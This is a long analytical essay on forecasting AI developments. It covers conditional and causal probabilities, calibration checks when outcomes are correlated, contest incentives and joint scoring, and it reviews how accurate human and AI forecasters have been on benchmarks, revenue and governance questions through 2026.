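The chance of a slowdown is 28%. The milestone arrives in 2027 in 55% of the futures without a slowdown and 18% of the futures with one, so its unconditional probability is 0.72 × 55% + 0.28 × 18%, or about 45%. The forecaster could truthfully say that the milestone probably won't arrive in 2027, but that it probably will if nobody slows down.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi disagrees with the AI Futures Project and puts the chance of the milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that collective action to slow AI would lengthen the timelines. If his figure allows for such a slowdown, that may explain some of the disagreement, because the AI Futures Project's figure assumes no substantial slowdown. The same group can also change its conditions between forecasts. In an earlier update, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on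 AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. That condition is stricter, because development could be slower than this even without a substantial slowdown, for example if companies use some of their computing power for safety tests.

### Conditional and causal claims

In the invented example, the milestone arrives in 55% of the futures where no slowdown happens. If a government could prevent any slowdown, the chance would be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%. The two figures differ because slowdowns are more common when AI progresses quickly. Learning that none happened is therefore evidence of slower progress, but preventing one is not.

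| | If we learn that it happened | If someone makes it happen |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 55% | 60% |
| Slowdown | 18% | 14% |
| Difference | 37 points | 46 points |

The middle column contains conditional probabilities and the last one contains causal estimates. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the causal estimates. If it used the conditional ones, it would underestimate the effect by 9 points.

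A forecast that extends technical trends and leaves out slowdowns is closer to the causal figure of 60%. An analyst who used that 60% in the formula for the unconditional probability would get 48% instead of 45%. This error is small, but it grows as the link between capability and slowdowns gets stronger.

The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example from elections. A bad economy in 2027 could be more likely if the Democrats win in 2026 simply because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues. The same problem affects the licensing law. If major incidents are more common in the years after such a law passes, the reason could be that legislators acted when they saw danger coming.

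One possible remedy is to include the common causes in the forecast. A forecaster estimates the state of the economy with and without a Democratic win for each combination of other conditions, such as whether there is a war and whether the economy was already weak. She then averages the differences between the paired estimates, weighting each difference by the probability of its combination. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. The method fails if the list leaves out an important common cause. Including variables that the election affects would also distort the answer by removing part of the effect the forecaster wants to measure.

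### Conditional forecasts from AI systems

A forecaster can do well on ordinary questions and still do badly on conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse on conditional ones. The systems tested seemed to misunderstand the concept. Researchers at the Institute expect gradual improvement, but think current systems are still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters. They are working on a benchmark to measure the difference.

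They also noted that an AI forecaster told to assume very fast AI progress raises its estimates for all AI-related questions without really working out the consequences. A scenario mixture built from such answers would show strong positive correlations between all the events, including those that fast progress might make less likely. An analyst can check for this by including some questions whose probabilities should fall in the fast scenario.

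Nobody can observe both what happens after a law passes and what would have happened without it. The Institute therefore plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, and replay from the same position many times to see the effect. They can then compare an AI system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts with the true frequencies. Astral Codex Ten argues that the gaps between the three kinds of forecast may be similar in the game and in the real world, even though the real world is harder to predict. That is a reasonable hope, but the game has fixed rules and a limited list of actions, so a system that does well in it could still miss the common causes that matter in politics.

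### Prices for combinations

A prediction market could in principle give joint probabilities directly, through a contract that pays only if several events all happen. Sports bettors call this a parlay, and each event in it a leg. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 12,639 parlay trades on Kalshi over 15 days in April and May 2026. Every parlay combined different games, so the legs should have been close to independent, and the fair price should have been close to the product of their separate prices.

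For parlays with two to four legs, the typical price was almost exactly that product. It was 7% above the product with eight legs, 22% with ten and 31% with eleven, though the groups with the most legs each had fewer than 70 trades. The excess could be a fee, a reserve against misjudging the joint probability, or the result of bettors overpaying for a chance at a large prize, and the data don't show which.

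Parlays also won less often than their prices implied. Those priced at $0.30 won about 24% of the time, and those priced at $0.40 about 30%. This is hard to reconcile with the result for small parlays. Moshrefi found that single-game prices were well calibrated at the same stage of a game, so a two-leg parlay priced at the product of its legs should win about as often as its price implies. Bettors may have picked overpriced legs. The shortfall may also be due to chance, because thousands of parlays over 15 days must share many of the same games, and a few upsets would make many of them lose together.

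Nobody has done a similar study for AI events, where the legs would be strongly linked. The two-world model implies that a parlay on the incident, the law and the agreement should trade at more than three times the product of its legs' prices. If it did, the sports data suggest that a markup alone would not explain the gap. Smaller gaps would be much harder to interpret. An analyst could also estimate the chance of a law given an incident by dividing the price of a parlay on both by the price of the incident alone, but any markup on the parlay would carry over to the estimate. If the true joint probability were 12% and the parlay cost $0.15, the implied chance of a law after an incident would be 55% instead of 44%.

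## Can calibration be checked when outcomes move together?

Suppose, as in the two-world example, that each of 30 AI events with the same deadline has a 60% chance in a fast world, which is 30% likely, and a 13% chance in a slower one. A forecaster who gives each event a 27.1% chance is exactly right, but she shouldn't expect the share that happens to be close to 27.1%. About 18 of the 30 happen in a fast world, and about four in a slower one.

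In the two-world example, the chance that 18 or more events happen is about one in six. Someone checking the forecaster's record who assumed the events were independent would expect about eight to happen and put the chance of 18 or more at about 1 in 6,400, so a count of 18 would look like proof that she was badly wrong. Suppose the checker calls her miscalibrated if three or fewer events happen, or 14 or more. This rule would wrongly reject a calibrated forecaster 59% of the time in the two-world example, compared with less than 4% of the time if the events were independent.

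Calibration tests commonly assume that outcomes are independent. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes this assumption as an important part of the standard statistical checks on weather forecasts. Weather forecasters get new weather every day, but the pace of AI progress over a given three years is observed only once.

### The effective number of events

A short derivation shows how much evidence a correlated record contains. Suppose *n* events each have probability *p*, and the outcomes of any two have correlation ρ. Each outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the share of events that happen is therefore

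$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

For *m* independent events it would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of events:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. In the two-world example, the covariance between two outcomes is the variance of the chance they share, 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.60 − 0.13)² = 0.0464. Dividing this by the variance of each outcome, 0.271 × 0.729, gives a correlation of about 0.235. Ten such events provide as much evidence as 3.2 independent ones, 30 as much as 3.8, and 300 as much as 4.2. The equivalent number of independent events never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 4.3, however many events there are.

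Much weaker correlations also matter in large groups. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of test prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The effective number of prompts is then 29% of the actual number.

According to the same paper, the formula matches only the variance, so using the effective number in other calculations is a rough approximation. In the two-world example, the chance that none of the 30 events happens is 1.1%, whereas for 3.8 independent events it would be about 30%. The formula is good for judging how far a record might stray from the forecasts, but not for calculating the probability of a particular result.

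### Cooke's Classical Model

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, depends on the same assumption. The test questions, called seeds, ask for quantities that the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each seed, an expert usually gives three values, which she thinks the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is calibrated, 5% of the answers should fall below her lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest.

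The model compares these expected shares, *p*ₖ, with the actual shares, *s*ₖ, over *N* seeds:

$$T = 2N\sum_k s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

An expert's calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a *T* at least as large as hers. The model multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow her ranges are to get her weight, and gives no weight to experts whose score is below a cut-off.

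With 20 seeds, a calibrated expert expects 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four ranges. If an expert instead gets 0, 4, 12 and 4, her *T* is 11.5 and her calibration score is 0.9%, so she would probably get little or no weight.

The model converts *T* into a score using a chi-squared distribution, which is right only if the seeds are independent and numerous enough. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that analysts rarely check this. Seeds are often the same quantity measured in several regions or years. If one shock raises all of them, most answers land in the upper ranges, and a calibrated expert gets a very poor score for missing that one shock.

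### Calleo's correction

Calleo's simplest correction divides *T* by the design effect. If the 20 seeds in the example carry as much information as ten independent ones, *T* falls to 5.8 and the expert's score rises to 12%. Existing software had a setting called calibration power that does the same thing, but there was no statistical basis for choosing its value. A more elaborate version of the correction simulates calibrated experts facing correlated seeds, then counts how often they do as badly as the real expert.

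To estimate the correlation, he describes each seed by its region, period and type of quantity, and checks whether similar seeds tend to have similar errors. He uses only the ranks of each expert's errors. Otherwise, an expert who is too low on everything could be excused because her constant bias would look like correlation.

He tested the scores on simulated experts who were all calibrated, so a 5% threshold should reject about 5% of them. When dependence was strongest, the classical score rejected 14% of them with 10 seeds and 68% with 100. The error grew because the score counts each seed as independent evidence, although the 100 seeds carried only about as much information as 13 independent ones. The simulation-based correction rejected 3% to 6% when it used the true correlations, but up to 13% in the most dependent cases when it used estimated ones.

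A fairer test also catches fewer bad experts. One simulated overconfident expert gave ranges only 65% as wide as they should have been. The classical score caught such experts 65% of the time with 30 independent seeds. It caught them 34% of the time when the seeds were fairly strongly dependent and the score was corrected using the true correlations.

Calleo then estimated the correlation in three published studies:

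| Study | Seeds | Effective number | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

In the oil study, the simulation-based correction raised the best expert's score from 1.1% to 10.7%, and the corrected score stayed above 5% under every set of assumptions tested. In the panel on political violence, all 15 experts had classical scores below 0.1%, and none got above 5% with the correction in the main analysis.

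These results depend on a model that links the seeds through a Gaussian copula, as in the common-factor model, and assumes that the correlation between two seeds fades as they differ in more attributes. The model also limits how far the correlation can extend. The estimates reached that limit in all three studies, so it partly determines the effective numbers. The Gaussian assumption also matters. When Calleo simulated a shared shock that changed the spread of all the answers, the corrected scores still rejected between 14% and 20% of calibrated experts.

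The correction didn't improve the pooled forecasts either. In his simulations, weights based on corrected scores did about as well on new questions as the classical weights, or slightly worse. Scores that are too low for everyone can still rank the worst experts last. The correction is therefore more useful for judging whether an expert is miscalibrated than for weighting her forecasts.

### Contests that reward gambling

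Correlation also changes what forecasters have an incentive to report. Suppose a contest uses the 30 events and gives its only prize to the entrant with the best logarithmic score. One entrant reports the correct 27.1% for every event. A second gambles on fast progress and reports 60%, and a third gambles on slower progress and reports 13%. The table shows their expected penalties per question.

| Forecast for every event | Fast world | Slower world | Average over both | Chance of winning |
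|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 29% |
| 27.1% | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 14% |
| 13% | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 57% |

The honest forecaster has the lowest average penalty but is the least likely to win, because she wins only if between six and twelve events happen, which is unusual in either world.

Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, give a similar example in which every event has either a 25% or a 75% chance, depending on one initial draw. A perfect forecaster says 50% for every event and looks worse than a rival who guessed the draw correctly. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe the same danger in tests of AI systems. A system answering questions in September 2024 about US politics in 2025 could get about an even chance of an excellent score by treating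 one result of the presidential election as certain. If researchers test many systems and keep the best, they may be selecting one that took such a gamble and was lucky.

People already gamble this way deliberately. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. It is less clear that language models do this, because the gamble works only if a system bets on the same driver in every question, and their answers are often inconsistent with each other.

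The simplest remedy is to pay every forecaster according to a proper score instead of giving one prize. If there has to be a single winner, the rules can reduce the incentive to gamble, but the known guarantees need conditions that AI events don't meet. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) presents a contest that almost always picks the best forecaster when there are enough events. Answering honestly is the best strategy in that contest only if news about one event doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the others.

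Frongillo and colleagues allow some correlation. Their contest draws the winner at random, with better odds for higher scores, so a narrow lead doesn't guarantee a win. They assume that each event may depend strongly on the others in a small block, but that everything outside the block barely changes its probability. The number of events their proof requires grows with the square of the block size. With ten forecasters, it requires about 295,000 events to be 95% sure that the winner's mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best if each block contains one event, and 100 times as many if each contains ten. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer events may be enough in practice. But a factor that affects every event, such as the pace of AI progress, violates the assumption however many questions the organiser adds.

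### Scoring and resampling by cluster

An analyst who has already collected correlated forecasts can at least avoid counting them as independent, for example by averaging the scores within each cluster and then weighting the clusters equally. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) does this with 3,171 questions from 39 papers. It averages the squared errors within each paper first, so a paper with hundreds of questions counts no more than a paper with ten.

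Equal weighting changes the average score but doesn't show how uncertain it is. To estimate that uncertainty, the analyst can resample whole clusters. They draw clusters at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original data, keeping all the questions in each cluster together. They then calculate the score, repeat the process thousands of times, and use the spread of the scores as the measure of uncertainty. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) recommends this method for chatbot conversations. In its data, 11,639 pairs of turns came from only 202 conversations, and ignoring the links between turns produced many more false positives.

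*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses the method to compare two ways of forecasting events. It resamples the data 10,000 times in clusters, each containing an event and all the questions about it. The better forecasting method improved the Brier score by 0.0025, with a 95% interval from 0.0014 to 0.0037. The paper estimates that a new test would need about 1,800 clusters to detect a gain that small reliably. Its final held-out test set contained 1,173 questions but only 947 clusters.

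AI forecasts may not have enough clusters for resampling to work. Three clusters allow only ten different resamples, ignoring order. If one driver links all the questions, there is just one cluster and every resample is identical to the original data, so the measured uncertainty would be zero when it should be very large.

### Scoring the joint forecast

Averaging and resampling correct for dependence between outcomes, but they don't test whether anyone forecast that dependence well. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023) argue in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* that forecasts of several quantities need to be evaluated jointly, because separate scores ignore how the quantities are linked. The logarithmic score can do this if the forecaster gives a probability to every combination of outcomes. Her penalty is then −ln of the probability she gave to the combination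 that happened.

Suppose two forecasters both give 27.1% to the incident, the law and the agreement. One assumes that the events are independent, and the other uses the two-world model. If each event is scored separately, they always tie. Their joint scores differ:

| Outcome by the end of 2029 | Penalty, independent | Penalty, two worlds |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Only the incident | 1.94 | 2.33 |
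| The incident and the law, but no agreement | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| All three | 3.92 | 2.71 |

If all three events happen, the result favours the two-world forecaster by 3.3 to 1 (*e* raised to the difference of 1.20). If only one happens, it favours the other forecaster by about 1.5 to 1. When the two-world model is true, its average advantage is 0.069 per set of three events. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 43 independent sets on average, or about 130 years of consecutive three-year windows.

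Joint scoring also reduces the honest forecaster's disadvantage in the 30-question contest. In a fast world, scoring each question separately puts her an average of 7.1 points behind the forecaster who said 60%. If she submits the two-world model as a joint forecast instead, she can never trail him by more than −ln 0.3, or 1.2 points, however many questions there are. She still can't win, because the probability she gives to any result is a weighted average of the two gamblers' probabilities, so at least one of them always scores at least as well.

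### Spreading questions over drivers

Organisers can get more evidence from the same number of questions by choosing questions that depend on different things. Suppose each driver links its questions as strongly as the pace of progress does in the two-world example, and the drivers are independent of each other. Then 30 questions are worth:

| Number of drivers | Questions per driver | Effective number of events |
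|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 20.4 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 |

A set of AI questions could include court rulings, chip exports, elections and benchmark scores, though their outcomes may still be partly linked. Choosing questions less related to AI would reduce the correlation, but a good score would then be weaker evidence of the forecaster's skill on AI.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The forecasts must start from different dates as well as resolve at different times, so that an uncertain election, for example, affects only one of the periods. Calleo advises recording what each question has in common with the others when writing it, since analysts need this information to estimate the correlation later. He also warns against randomly splitting related questions between the set used to choose experts and the set used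 to test them. The same surprise would then affect both sets, so experts who happened to guess it would score well on both.

### One history

None of these methods can fully distinguish a shared bias from one unlucky draw of the driver. Suppose 18 of the forecaster's 30 events happen. She may be calibrated and have seen a fast world, which had a 30% chance, or her forecasts may have been far too low because events like these always had a 60% chance. A reader who initially considered the two explanations equally likely should now give the second a 77% chance, because the first also required a fast world.

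If she had forecast 300 events and 180 had happened, the reader should still give the second explanation a 77% probability. With the extra questions, the reader can tell more precisely that the events had about a 60% chance in this history, but not how often such histories occur. Asking more forecasters doesn't help either, because they all face the same outcomes. If the whole panel's forecasts were too low, the cause could still be a shared mistake or a shared surprise.

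Calleo suggests using evidence from outside the survey, such as historical records of how much the seeds tend to vary together. Analysts often have decades of data for oil prices or economic growth, but advanced AI has no comparable history.

Forecasters can make part of the problem testable by stating conditional forecasts in advance. If she had written down 60% for events in a fast world and 13% for events in a slower one, along with a rule for telling which world had arrived, the 18 events would support her 60%. Her 30% chance of a fast world would still have been tested only once.

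## How accurate have forecasts of AI events been?

Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks and how much AI companies would earn. They were more accurate about the wider economy, where most expected little change by now, and they overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. The main collections of resolved AI forecasts contain no questions about laws, so the accuracy of forecasts about laws is mostly unknown.

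### Older forecasts

In 2019, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. It later analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Most came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Overall, the site's combined forecasts showed no clear bias in either direction. But AI systems scored better on benchmarks than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than expected.

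Those overestimates are weak evidence about AI. Some of the computing questions tracked the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers that appear in six months may depend on conference deadlines. The size of the errors is more informative. When an outcome fell below the forecast's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, only a fifth of such outcomes would be below the 10th percentile.

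The 2022 persuasion tournament asked its 169 superforecasters and domain experts about the near future as well as catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of the tournament's 172. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
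|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (expert knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and experts who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology, so their errors on AI don't come from a general habit of underestimating technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

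Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did worse than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The group median was much more accurate than individuals but showed no advantage over extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Near-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk, so these results give no reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists about 2100.

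Nobody can yet score the AI Impacts surveys' forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task. The median date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 survey's median date was 24 years away, within that range, but the 2016 survey's was 45 years away.

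### Forecasts for 2025

More recently, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

| Measure | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts set the baseline of 1) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
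| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

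Three levels have two values because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores, and the organisers updated the form several weeks after releasing it.

On benchmarks, these forecasters did much better than the tournament's participants. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and they were also an unusual group. Most came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Within the survey, though, respondents who expected this so early were no more accurate than the rest.

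Even this group expected only about half the revenue that the companies achieved. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The three companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the $6.4 billion figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

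Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do.

### Forecasts for 2026

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts and is the best guide to the most recent errors. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, so he scores his own forecasts along with other people's. All the forecasts below are for the end of 2026.

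| Measure | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40.7% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026, according to Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (median LEAP expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
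| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd |

The FrontierMath forecast was clearly too low, since models passed it a year early. The 94% figure is a less certain answer to the LEAP question, because that question counts only problems that existed in April 2025.

The 14% forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was also a clear miss, because the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025. The percentages make the miss look larger than it was. According to a commenter on the Institute's post, the set had 15 hard problems, and the four best models had each solved one when the survey opened. The forecast therefore meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

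Todd says that most people expected a METR time horizon of three hours and that models reached it in April. The Forecasting Research Institute dates the result to 8 May, and it exceeded only the public's forecast. The experts' median forecast was 18 minutes above the result, and the superforecasters' was 24 minutes above it. With more than seven months of the year left, both forecasts looked likely to be too low, but this result alone doesn't show that they were.

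The revenue figure agrees with press reports. In August 2026, Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion, and The Business Times reported that OpenAI's was above $40 billion. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so it can fall before the question resolves.

### The Millennium Prize claim

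The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that it would happen that year.

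In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd notes that mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof and that validation could take several years. Until they do, the forecasts remain unresolved. Even if the proof holds, a forecaster who said 5% for 2026 may avoid the logarithmic penalty of 3.0 if her question goes by the date the proof is accepted rather than the date it was produced.

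Todd explains his low figure by a distinction many people made between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas. He expected AI to do well at the first long before it could do the second.

### Forecasts that were too fast or about right

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Critics thought this was far too fast. Todd cites the group's own estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario. The scenario even underestimated the largest AI company's annualised revenue, putting it at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. The scenario described the path the group considered most likely, which was earlier than its median forecast, so the group should have expected events to run somewhat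 behind the scenario, roughly as they have.

Todd judges that the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, but only a little. A reader who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. That test is generous, since it lets a date slip by a factor of three. Many of their statements can't be scored. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will arrive "pretty soon".

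Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. This was an easier forecast than the others, because assuming no change would have given the same answer. Most also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts that its author made in January. In each of five areas, she named one task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. By 13 August, AI systems had done two of the five easier tasks: playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably done a third task, making a simple visual novel. They seemed close to making a four-minute film, but nobody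 had clearly shown an AI system organising a child's birthday party.

Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably completed only the publishable mathematics paper, and it was still far from organising a wedding. The author concludes that AI is reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. Yet if her probabilities were calibrated, AI should complete about four easier tasks and one harder one by the end of the year, and the August count was compatible with that. She also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too.

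### Laws, pauses and risk levels

The resolved questions in the Metaculus set, the 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey include no AI law. The nearest thing is a group of questions in the survey about OpenAI's own risk ratings, which determine the precautions it takes. Respondents gave the following probabilities that each rating would rise during 2025:

| Risk | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
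|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Models acting on their own | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The average logarithmic penalty for the three resolved questions is 0.715, slightly worse than the 0.693 for answering 50% each time. Most of the penalty comes from the weapons question. Epoch AI found that many respondents doubted models would give useful help to people without expert training. The same company made all three decisions under its own rules, so the three results are much weaker evidence than three independent events would be.

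Several well-known governance questions now have answers. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, New York finalised the RAISE Act, and OpenAI paused some of its training. These outcomes are a test of forecasters only if people wrote down probabilities beforehand, and anyone searching for such forecasts now may notice the striking ones first.

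At least one market forecast of a pause has a clear date. In October 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 40% chance to a pause at Anthropic that month. Anthropic announced its delay a month after the window closed. A handful of such cases is not a systematic record of how accurate these forecasts are.

### AI systems as forecasters

On general questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The professionals still have some advantage as individuals, since four of the ten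 beat every bot.

Other contests have had similar results. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future (2026), a blog whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such contests to exhibition matches because they are less strict than a head-to-head test.

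ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, takes half its questions from data such as share prices and half from forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every year.

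The platform questions raise a further doubt, because AI systems can see the market's price and copy it. *The copier line* compared 527 ForecastBench entries with those prices. After correction for multiple comparisons, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. One model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the resolved questions favour short-range topics with plenty of data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point is fair and matters here because many AI questions have little data and distant deadlines.

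There is much less evidence on questions about AI itself. The 5% for a Millennium Prize Problem came from AI forecasters as well as human ones. Metaculus describes a question about how well bots would rank in one of its own quarterly cups. Professional forecasters gave the outcome a 0.7% chance and bots gave it 81%. The outcome occurred, so the professionals received a logarithmic penalty of 4.96 and the bots received 0.21.

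The professionals looked up two bots, found them in 277th and 299th place, and assumed they would stay there. The forecasting bots failed to find the current ranking and expected AI to improve. They were right partly because they didn't have the ranking, so the result is a poor reason to trust them on the next question.

A simple trend did well on the same subject. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, cites an October 2025 estimate of when AI would match superforecasters, made by extending ForecastBench scores in a straight line. The central estimate was November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Four months before that central date, the Institute announced that AI had likely reached parity.

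### One shared error or a lasting bias

Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations for the repeated underestimates, one of which is that forecasters made a single mistake about the pace of progress between 2022 and 2026. AI capabilities rise together, so that mistake affected every forecast that depended on the pace.

How poor the tournament's forecasts look depends on how correlated its four AI achievements were. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chances would be 2.3% and 8.6%, respectively. Strong correlation makes the result much less surprising, though the superforecasters' forecasts look poor even then.

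The other explanation is that good forecasters' usual method works badly for AI. They start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the present case. This keeps them from overreacting to news, but it can make their forecasts far too low when a quantity grows several-fold each year. For AI, they might do better starting from scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as developers use more computing power and data.

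Todd's account of his own errors supports this second explanation. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores grow. When a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards, so the bias may disappear once forecasters change their method.

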